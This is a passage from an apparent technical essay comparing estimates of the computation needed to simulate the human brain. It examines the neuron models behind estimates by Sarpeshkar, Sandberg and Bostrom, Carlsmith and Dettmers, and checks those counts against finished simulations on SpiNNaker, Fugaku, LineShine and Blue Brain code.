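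Counting dendritic computation per arriving spike also fits dendrites poorly, because branches with open NMDA channels need computation at every time step. At 1 spike per second, Kurzweil's allowance easily covers the 275 FLOPs per millisecond for the human pyramidal cell's 25 branches, but at 0.1 spikes per second it does not.

### Hodgkin-Huxley neurons that compute only when they fire

Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate, which Carlsmith describes, included a neuron model and gave a lower bound of 6e16 FLOP/s. With 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, about 1.2e15 spikes arrive per second. Sarpeshkar allowed roughly 50 FLOPs for each, with 40 for the synapse's gradual response over 20 ms and the rest for multiplying by the synaptic weight and for learning. These synaptic operations account for essentially the whole total.

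For the neuron he used Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs, which covers one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, but he appears to have counted it once per spike. The choice makes a large difference:

- once per spike: 86 billion × 5 × 1,200 = 5.2e14 FLOP/s, about 1% of his total
- once per millisecond: 86 billion × 1,000 × 1,200 = 1.0e17 FLOP/s, more than everything else combined

At 5 spikes per second, 1,200 FLOPs per spike is 6,000 FLOP/s per neuron, only slightly more than the 5,000 that an LIF neuron needs. So although the estimate refers to the Hodgkin-Huxley model, it includes only enough computation to simulate LIF neurons.

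Counting a neuron's computation per spike makes little sense because most of it happens between spikes, when the neuron combines its inputs. The spike is the most predictable part, so Sun and colleagues could replace it with a stored trajectory. Sarpeshkar's synapse term includes some of the work between spikes, since it counts 40 FLOPs over 20 ms for each recent input, or two per millisecond. If a program merged the responses of similar synapses, as Brette and colleagues describe, that term would fall to about 1.2e16. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons updated every 0.1 ms would then make up about 90% of the total.

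The same assumption probably affects a well-known estimate of the brain's efficiency. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, cited his 2010 book and estimated that the brain uses about 0.2 femtojoules (2e-16 joules) per FLOP. At 6e16 FLOP/s, that comes to 12 watts, roughly what a brain uses. If he had counted the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons every millisecond, the same 12 watts would have covered 1.6e17 FLOP/s, at less than 0.1 femtojoules per FLOP.

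Henry Markram's estimate for a very detailed brain simulation, 1e18 FLOP/s, also looks too small for the model he had in mind. That is about 12,000 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, enough for ten Hodgkin-Huxley compartments with nothing left for synapses. Simulating a brain of detailed layer 5 cells in real time would take 280 to 700 times as much, so a simulation on a 1e18 FLOP/s machine would have to run far slower than real time or use much simpler cells.

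### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives a separate computing requirement for emulating a particular brain in software at each of several levels of detail. The table shows some of these figures, as reported by Carlsmith and by AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The last column is each total divided by 1e11 neurons and 1,000 ms.

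| Level | FLOP/s | FLOPs per neuron per ms |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | 1e15 | 10 |
| Spiking neural network | 1e18 | 10,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 1e22 | 1e8 |
| Metabolome (the cell's small molecules) | 1e25 | 1e11 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 | 1e13 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 | 1e29 |

The figure in the spiking-network row comes from synapses, although dividing it by the number of neurons gives eight times the computation of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Carlsmith traces the row to 1e15 entities, 10 FLOPs per entity per step and 1,000 steps per second. He also points out that these factors multiply to 1e19, not the published 1e18. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and at most about 1e15 synapses, so the entities must be synapses, updated every millisecond even when no spike arrives. Adding 1e11 Izhikevich neurons would raise the published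 figure by 0.1%, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would raise it by 12%. If a program updated the synapses only when spikes arrived, at 0.1 to 1 per second, they would need 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and the choice of neuron model would greatly affect the total.

The electrophysiology level does imply a detailed cell. It requires 1e8 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, 12 to 30 times the bottom-up count for the layer 5 cell, which is one of the brain's larger neurons. If this level also has 1e15 entities, each gets 10,000 FLOPs per millisecond, enough to simulate eight Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons.

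Sandberg and Bostrom also projected the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power. According to AI Impacts, their projections for ordinary computers were 2042 for the spiking network, 2068 for electrophysiology and 2087 for the metabolome. Their projections based on the growth of supercomputers were 2019, 2033 and 2044, respectively.

Their report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. In an informal poll, participants seemed to agree that the necessary detail lies somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. That range runs from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s and includes the whole electrophysiology level, so it does little to narrow the choice of neuron model. Carlsmith thinks strong selection effects probably determined who attended. Two participants, Merkle and Freitas, had earlier published estimates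 with no neuron term. The poll was also about emulation rather than task performance.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a standard for how much detail a copy of the brain needs. Brain activity may be chaotic, in which case no copy could follow the original exactly, but a copy whose errors were smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from it. Teeter and colleagues used a similar test for single neurons when they compared a model's errors with the cell's variation between repeated trials.

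### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith states which neuron models he assumes. His low estimate uses a ReLU, a unit common in artificial neural networks that outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At one FLOP per neuron every 10 ms, 1e11 neurons need 1e13 FLOP/s. The same number of Izhikevich neurons with 1 ms steps need about 1e15 FLOP/s, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 0.1 ms steps need about 1e17. His estimate for synapses also runs from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, so neurons account for about half of the combined total at either end.

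He considered the Izhikevich model a decent default because it reproduces more behaviours than simple integrate-and-fire models with roughly the same amount of arithmetic. He thought using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons throughout the brain would be overkill for performing tasks, mainly because simpler models have had some success at predicting spikes. Apart from the result of Beniaguev and colleagues, he saw little evidence that dendrites dramatically change the amount of computation needed. He had the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree with him.

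Some of his other reasons concern the Hodgkin-Huxley model itself. Dong Song, one of the experts he interviewed, said that the effects of its ion channels are highly redundant, so fewer equations could produce the same behaviour. Izhikevich claimed more strongly in 2003 that his own model differs from a whole class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. Paul Christiano could not think of a function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model has a property that would be useful to a programmer and that simpler building blocks lack. A locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use its detailed biophysics to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly.

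These arguments are reasonable but indirect, and they are stronger against simulating ion channels than against including dendrites. Christiano's argument also does not settle whether the neuron's overall input-output function is complex, as Carlsmith points out.

He relied heavily on Izhikevich's 2004 operation counts and said he had not verified them. The counts per step are correct, but the time steps are less certain. A Hodgkin-Huxley step of 0.05 ms would double his high estimate, and an Izhikevich step of 0.1 ms would raise his default to about 1.4e16.

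The 1e15 that people most often quote from him is an overall judgement that this much is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance. In an appendix he also gives probabilities for a model with a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its biological counterpart:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What the range allows for neurons |
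|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | fewer than 100 FLOP/s each, so fewer than 100 firing decisions per second |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | integrate-and-fire models with steps of about 1 ms |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | anything from Izhikevich to Hodgkin-Huxley |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | large surrogate networks, or synapses updated at every step |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | detail that he sees little positive reason to include |

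LIF neurons with 1 ms steps use half of a 1e15 FLOP/s total, and Izhikevich neurons exceed it, at 1.3e15 before rounding. Carlsmith acknowledges that this total leaves little room for dendrites, and he thinks short-term changes in synapses probably take at least a few FLOPs per spike.

### Dettmers's convolutional neurons

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, argued in a blog post that the brain needs at least 1.075e21 FLOP/s, and that a technological singularity was therefore unlikely this century. He began with the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, which filters a neuron's input, passes the result through a non-linear function and draws spikes at random at the resulting rate. He then added dendritic spikes, which he compared to a step in convolutional networks that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. In his view, each neuron works much like a whole convolutional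 network.

His total is a single product:

86 billion neurons × 200 steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 recent steps × 250 branches × 5 recent steps

The 250 branches are 50 dendrites with five branches each. The two factors of five are included because a signal lasts in the cell for about five steps. Each neuron takes 12.5 million FLOPs per millisecond, close to the 18 million for the seven-layer surrogate, which is also a convolutional network.

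Multiplying synapses by branches is the main problem. It implies a separate operation for every pair of synapse and branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch of the tree. Multiplying the two fives has a similar flaw, because a few stored values that fade over time can replace the repeated reading of old steps, as in the Branch-ELM. Adding the parts instead, with one FLOP per synapse and 11 per branch, gives:

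10,000 + 250 × 11 = 12,750 FLOPs per step

At 200 steps per second, this comes to 2.2e17 FLOP/s for the brain, about 1/5,000 of Dettmers's estimate from the same numbers. If the program processed each synapse only when a spike arrived there, once a second on average, the total would be about 5e16 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the branches.

The inputs to Dettmers's formula also look too high. He lists about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites for the adult brain, but the formula implies 860 trillion synapses and 4.3 trillion dendrites. He notes that 50 billion of the neurons are granule cells with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

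He acknowledged that Euler's method can reproduce the activity of real neurons with little computation, but he chose convolution because standard training methods can then learn the model's parameters. He considered his total a lower bound because it omits the computation for learning, signals inside dendritic spines, gene regulation and much else. Those omissions could matter, but they don't justify the multiplication.

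### Estimates without a neuron model

Several estimates don't need to assume a neuron model. Some scale up from a system that does part of the brain's work. According to Carlsmith, Hans Moravec did this in 1988, starting with 1e9 calculations per second for the retina and reaching 1e14 for the brain. Eric Drexler compared AI systems with the brain regions that do similar jobs and concluded in 2019 that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. AI Impacts instead compared the brain's communication capacity with that of computers and got 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

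Estimates that don't include a neuron model offer a rough check on those that do. Moravec's and Drexler's totals are compatible with simple point models, while the AI Impacts range is compatible with both simple point models and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The methods are too uncertain to be used to choose between the neuron models.

One of Kurzweil's estimates contains a neuron model. He took a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed about 1e8 calculations per second, and scaled that up to 1e15 per second for the whole brain. This works out to 10 calculations per neuron per millisecond, between what the LIF and Izhikevich models need.

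Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a fixed power supply sets a loose limit on computation. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. His rough figure for a brain of detailed layer 5 cells, 1e24 FLOP/s, is more than a hundred times higher, while the bottom-up count of 2.8e20 to 7.0e20 FLOP/s is below the limit. The limit doesn't establish which count is right, because simulating a physical system can take more arithmetic than the system itself performs.

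### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues includes a reference case with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses whose strength changes briefly with use. Running it in real time takes 1.4e19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses. The other 2%, about 2.8e17 FLOP/s, is for the neurons and works out to 3,300 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. With 0.1 ms steps, that is about 65 FLOPs per compartment per step, roughly half of Izhikevich's count for a Hodgkin-Huxley update.

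Synapses account for most of the computation because the program updates all of them 10,000 times a second. With about 170 trillion synapses, each update works out at eight FLOPs. If the program updated each synapse only when a spike arrived, once a second on average, the synapses would need 1.4e15 FLOP/s at the same eight FLOPs per update. Updating a synapse after a long gap between spikes would take more than eight FLOPs, but even at 50 the synapses would need only 8.5e15 FLOP/s. Neurons would then account for about 97% of the computation, although the modelled biology would be the same.

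*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its 1e15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith, so it also assumes his simple point neurons and spike-driven synapses. The reference case of Zanichelli and colleagues is 14,000 times higher. Updating their synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce that gap by a factor of about 50. Most of the remaining factor of nearly 300 comes from using five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments with 0.1 ms steps instead of one simple neuron with 1 ms steps.

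## Checking the counts against simulations that have been run

Every total so far is arithmetic on paper. Finished simulations offer a check, because a program cannot have performed more operations than its machine allows. If the slowdown is the number of seconds a machine needs to simulate one second of brain activity, then:

operations per neuron per ms ≤ FLOP/s × slowdown / (number of neurons × 1,000)

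The result depends on whether the formula uses peak or sustained FLOP/s. Peak FLOP/s is the hardware's theoretical maximum, with every arithmetic unit busy at every clock tick, so it gives an upper bound that holds for any program but is usually very loose. Sustained FLOP/s is the speed a program actually reached. It gives the average number of operations the program performed per neuron, including work on synapses and any waste, so it is still an upper bound on the neuron term.

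### The cortical microcircuit

The standard benchmark is Potjans and Diesmann's 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface, which has about 80,000 LIF neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to run it faster. Fixed-step programs update the neurons at least every 0.1 ms. Ten seconds of activity contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion deliveries to synapses, so the average neuron fires about three times a second and receives about 12 spikes per millisecond.

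An LIF neuron with decaying inputs needs about 10 operations per step, or 100 per millisecond, and arriving spikes add about a dozen more per millisecond. The table compares this total of roughly 110 with the number of operations the machines could have performed. The slowdowns come from Senk and colleagues, and the last column uses peak speeds, in 64-bit arithmetic for the processors and 32-bit for the graphics chips.

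| Year | Machine | Slowdown | Peak operations available per neuron per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Six Intel Xeon processors | 4.6 | 170,000 |
| 2018 | One V100 graphics chip | 1.8 | 320,000 |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1.0 | 26,000 |
| 2022 | Two AMD EPYC processors | 0.67 | 34,000 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics chip | 0.27 | 280,000 |

The V100 row uses a peak of 1.4e13 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith's figure of 1e14 FLOP/s for the same chip applies to low-precision matrix arithmetic. SpiNNaker's cores have no floating-point hardware, so its entry is a count of ordinary instructions.

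All these ceilings are more than 200 times the paper count, so they are consistent with it but too loose to confirm it. They can also change while the model stays the same. In 2018 SpiNNaker ran the network 20 times slower than real time on six boards. A year later, improved software let it reach real time on 12 boards of the same type, which lowered the ceiling tenfold. A cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips has since run the same network 20 times faster than real time.

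Simulations on small, old or slow machines can give tighter upper limits on the computation per neuron than record-breaking runs. Izhikevich's 2003 program simulated 1,000 neurons in real time on a 1 GHz PC, which left 1,000 clock ticks per neuron per millisecond for everything, including synapses. Its neuron updates take 23 operations. The simple version of the Allen Institute's mouse visual cortex model took three minutes per simulated second for 230,000 neurons on one core. That is 0.8 microseconds per neuron per millisecond, or about 2,300 ticks at 3 GHz. Single-core runs are a good starting point for a useful limit because no time goes to waiting for other machines.

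Senk and colleagues warn that a speed record counts only if the simulation is as accurate as the reference. This network's statistical tests are easy to pass in one respect, because the correlations stay the same when a single average weight replaces all the individual weights between two groups of neurons. A program can therefore regenerate connections with a random number generator instead of storing them, which greatly reduces memory traffic. This shortcut would not work in a network whose synapses learn.

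### Runs at the scale of a human brain

The largest simulations of point neurons are known mainly for their size. In 2009 Ananthanarayanan and colleagues presented cortical simulations with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The Digital Brain, also known as the Digital Twin Brain, reached 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in 2024 on 14,012 graphics chips, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, though it does not store information about individual synapses. These sizes show how much a machine could hold, but checking operation counts also requires knowing how much slower than real time each simulation ran.

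Press coverage of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has blurred the difference between simulations that were run and projections. Futurism reported that researchers had "demonstrated" that a network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on it. The paper behind the story, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), measured runs on a different machine, Leonardo in Italy. The largest had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. For bigger networks, four processes on a single node built their share of the network as though the rest existed, then stopped before simulating any activity. This tests whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to build, but not how fast it would run.

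Golosio and colleagues measured the slowdown of a smaller network, which models 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 V100 chips it ran about 15 times slower than real time. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.6 million operations per neuron per millisecond of simulated time, about 15,000 times the paper count for LIF neurons with 0.1 ms steps. This upper bound is so loose because each chip held one area, about 130,000 neurons, and didn't have enough memory for a second.

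*CerebroSim* describes a 2026 simulation of 86 billion LIF neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It used 18,432 nodes and sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak. Feng and colleagues report a computing time of roughly 2,900 seconds but not how much brain time the run covered, so the number of operations per neuron per millisecond of brain time can't be calculated directly. The program performed about 8.2e8 operations per neuron in total, which is 8,200 per millisecond if the run covered 100 seconds of activity and 82,000 if it covered 10 seconds. For the figure to be a few hundred, the run would have had to cover about an hour of brain time in 48 minutes, and Feng and colleagues would surely have mentioned simulating a whole brain faster than real time.

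Much of the arithmetic in that run therefore probably had little to do with the LIF equation. The model gives each neuron random background input, and one version of the program regenerates synapses, with their weights and delays, each time a spike arrives. Both require generating random numbers, and that arithmetic isn't included in a count based on the neuron's equations.

### Detailed neurons

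The 2025 mouse cortex simulation is a much better test, because its slowdown and sustained speed are both public. Kuriyama and colleagues simulated 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Arkhipov, a member of the team, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31e15 FLOP/s.

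- sustained: 7.31e15 × 32 / (9 million × 1,000) = 2.6e7 operations per neuron per ms
- peak, at about 4.5e17 FLOP/s for the nodes used: 1.6e9 operations per neuron per ms

Even the peak figure is a sixth of the 1e10 that Carlsmith tentatively gave for the layer 5 cell. That cell is larger than the average cortical neuron, but it would have to take nearly 400 times as much computation for his figure to match the sustained one.

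The sustained figure is also 3 to 8 times higher than the bottom-up count for the layer 5 cell, which is harder to explain because the mouse neurons should be simpler. The simulator, Neulite, specialises in "perisomatic" models, which have active channels only around the cell body. A passive stretch of dendrite needs about 11 operations per step, versus about 500 for an active apical compartment in the layer 5 cell.

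Synapses could account for part of the difference. The network has about 2,900 per neuron. If the program updates each one at every step, with roughly ten operations per update and 40 steps per millisecond, the synapses take 1.2 million operations per neuron per millisecond, or about a twentieth of the total. Neulite's website lists 260 billion synapses, ten times the number in the paper's title. That would account for nearly half of the difference, but 29,000 synapses per neuron is far above the usual range. More likely, the estimated speed includes many operations that the equations don't strictly require.

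Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020), of the Blue Brain Project, provide a count instead of a bound. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, they went through the code for three published networks by hand and added up the operations and the data that had to move between memory and processor, assuming that synaptic events arrive at a rate of 1 Hz. One network uses LIF neurons, another is Blue Brain's detailed model of a piece of cortex, and the third is the point-neuron version of that model made by Rössert and colleagues.

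| | LIF network | Simplified Blue Brain | Detailed Blue Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per ms | 230 | 17,000 | 8.5 million |
| Data moved per neuron per ms | 1 kB | 130 kB | 31 MB |
| Memory needed to store one neuron | 270 kB | 10 kB | 2.9 MB |
| Neurons one core can run in real time | 3,400 | 170 | 0.34 |

The detailed count of 8.5 million is just above the range of 3.2 to 8.1 million that the bottom-up method gave for the layer 5 cell. An exact match would not be meaningful, because the two counts describe different cells and the Blue Brain code does extra work by updating every synapse at every step. Still, the counts agree on the order of magnitude, which makes them a better check than any of the peak-speed bounds. For the LIF network, 230 operations per millisecond would be 23 per 0.1 ms step, close to the 20 for an adaptive LIF neuron with decaying inputs.

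The neurons in the middle column take 14 times as many operations as Izhikevich's figure for Hodgkin-Huxley, even though they are point neurons. The extra arithmetic comes mostly from the synapses, which Rössert and colleagues kept in nearly full detail. Each synapse changes the membrane's conductance and varies in strength with recent use. A brain of 86 billion such neurons would need about 1.5e18 FLOP/s. The synapse model is therefore worth checking before assuming that a point-neuron simulation has a low operation count.

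### Where the time goes

Multiplying the operations per neuron by the number of neurons a core can run gives the core's useful speed, which is about 0.8 billion FLOP/s for the LIF network and 2.9 billion for both Blue Brain networks. The processor that Cremonesi and Schürmann used can in principle reach tens of billions of FLOP/s per core, and most of the shortfall comes from waiting for data.

Each operation in these programs requires moving four to eight bytes between main memory and the processor. Current chips can do arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the data for it. Each LineShine node can perform 1.2e14 FLOP/s, and its fastest memory delivers about 8e12 bytes per second, or one byte for every 15 operations the node could perform. At the LIF network's ratio of 0.23 operations per byte, a node could not exceed about 1.8e12 FLOP/s, or 1.5% of its peak. *CerebroSim* sustained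 1.3e12 FLOP/s per node. The agreement may be partly luck, since the ratio comes from a different program, but the memory limit explains why a well-written simulation can run at 1% of peak.

The bottleneck depends on the model. In the LIF network, delivering spikes takes most of the running time, and updating the neurons takes very little. Each spike changes a few bytes for each of its targets, which are scattered through memory in an order the processor can't predict. The processor fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, so it moves a whole block to change a single number. The delivery work grows with the firing rate.

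In the two Blue Brain networks, the program spends most of each time step on synapses and ion channels, split about equally between updating their state and computing their currents. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that in these simulations the type of synapse affects performance more than the shape of the cell does. Both networks use conductance-based synapses and saturate the memory bandwidth with fewer cores than the LIF network does, although one has full dendritic trees and the other has none.

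Programmers can reduce the time spent waiting for memory by advancing one neuron through several time steps before moving on to the next, which keeps its data in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor's arithmetic units. They can advance it only by the shortest delay in the network, because after that a spike from another neuron could arrive. In the simplified Blue Brain network the shortest delay is a single step, so this method saves no time and memory bandwidth determines the running time entirely. In the detailed network, memory bandwidth still accounts for about 60% of the running time.

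When all the data fits in the fastest cache, the time goes to the arithmetic of updating state variables, and exponentials take a significant part of that time in the Blue Brain networks. The LIF network would run 34 times faster than it does using main memory and the detailed one 2.4 times faster, though a single detailed neuron is too big for that cache. The detailed model gains the least because it already spends much of its time computing. Operation counts therefore predict running time best for small networks and for detailed neurons, and worst for large networks of simple neurons, which most brain estimates assume.

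These results come from a performance model, a set of formulas for running time, which Cremonesi and Schürmann checked against benchmarks with unconnected neurons. They left out learning and replaced random transmitter release with its average. An earlier version of the work, *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), reached the same main conclusions.

### Memory and the links between machines

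A brain-sized network of LIF neurons would load LineShine's resources unevenly. The table combines the LIF counts with the machine's specifications to show how many nodes would be needed to run 86 billion neurons in real time, considering each resource separately.

| Resource | Requirement | LineShine nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at peak speed | 2.0e16 FLOP/s | 164 |
| Memory capacity | enough to hold the *CerebroSim* network | 4,608 |
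| Traffic to the fastest memory | 8.6e16 bytes per second | about 10,800 |

The capacity figure is the smallest part of the machine on which Feng and colleagues could fit their whole-brain model. The traffic figure is probably too high for that model, because Cremonesi and Schürmann's LIF neurons have many more synapses than *CerebroSim*'s average of about 1,200. Even so, arithmetic is by far the smallest of the three requirements. Four nodes would be enough for it at the plain count of five operations per millisecond.

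One way around the limit is to store less. *CerebroSim* keeps index entries only for neurons that have targets on the local machine, which cut memory use to 65% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain. Regenerating the synapses when they are needed cut it to 22%. Regeneration saves memory but adds arithmetic, which the machine has plenty of capacity for. A more efficient program can therefore perform more operations per neuron.

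The links between nodes are the other problem. In the *CerebroSim* run, the average spike message was 357 bytes long, and the average process had to send to about 19,000 others. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so these messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that share part of their route. Because real spikes take time to travel, about 76 steps on average, they also send the messages while the processors keep computing. Together, these changes made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than the standard method of sharing every spike with every process. When they spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little computation to keep it busy while spikes were being sent, and efficiency fell to 71%.

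Golosio and colleagues also name spike communication as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. At large scale, it narrows the speed difference between neuron models. Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that an LIF network runs about 10,000 times faster than a detailed one on ten machines, but only about 100 times faster on a large cluster, where message delays dominate. An estimate of the two models' relative computational demands based on a pair of supercomputer runs could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

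This confirms the hardware limits that Zanichelli and colleagues identify for simulations of mammal brains. The limits matter less for small animals, because a single graphics chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

### What a run can confirm

A measured run can show that a count is too high but not that it is too low, because a program always performs some operations that the equations don't need. The Fugaku simulation rules out Carlsmith's 1e10, but no run of LIF neurons comes close to ruling out a count of five or a hundred.

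Comparing two models on the same type of machine is more informative, because some of the inefficiency cancels out. In the Allen Institute's two versions of mouse visual cortex, each simple neuron used about 0.0008 core-seconds per simulated second. Each detailed neuron used about 28, or 35,000 times as much, if the detailed neurons account for nearly all of the time. Cremonesi and Schürmann's counts for their detailed and LIF neurons give a ratio of 37,000, but the running times they predict differ by a factor of only 10,000. The three ratios agree to within a factor of four, which is about as close as one can expect with different cells and software.

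A single running time can't separate the neuron term from the synapse term, but timing the same network at several firing rates can, because extrapolating to a rate of zero leaves only the time spent on updates. For a detailed network, the running time should hardly change with the firing rate, as Cremonesi and Schürmann predict for Blue Brain's network.

A simulation's speed does not show whether its time step was short enough or its neuron model detailed enough. Senk and colleagues can compare microcircuit runs because they have reference data for that network, but there are no such data for a human-scale run.

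The efficiency of these runs can be used to estimate the peak speed a machine needs for a given operation count. *CerebroSim* and the Fugaku simulation sustained 1.1% and 1.6% of peak speed, respectively. At that efficiency, simulating a brain of Izhikevich neurons in real time, with synapses that take few operations to simulate, would require 1.2e15 FLOP/s in total and a supercomputer with a peak of about 1e17 FLOP/s.
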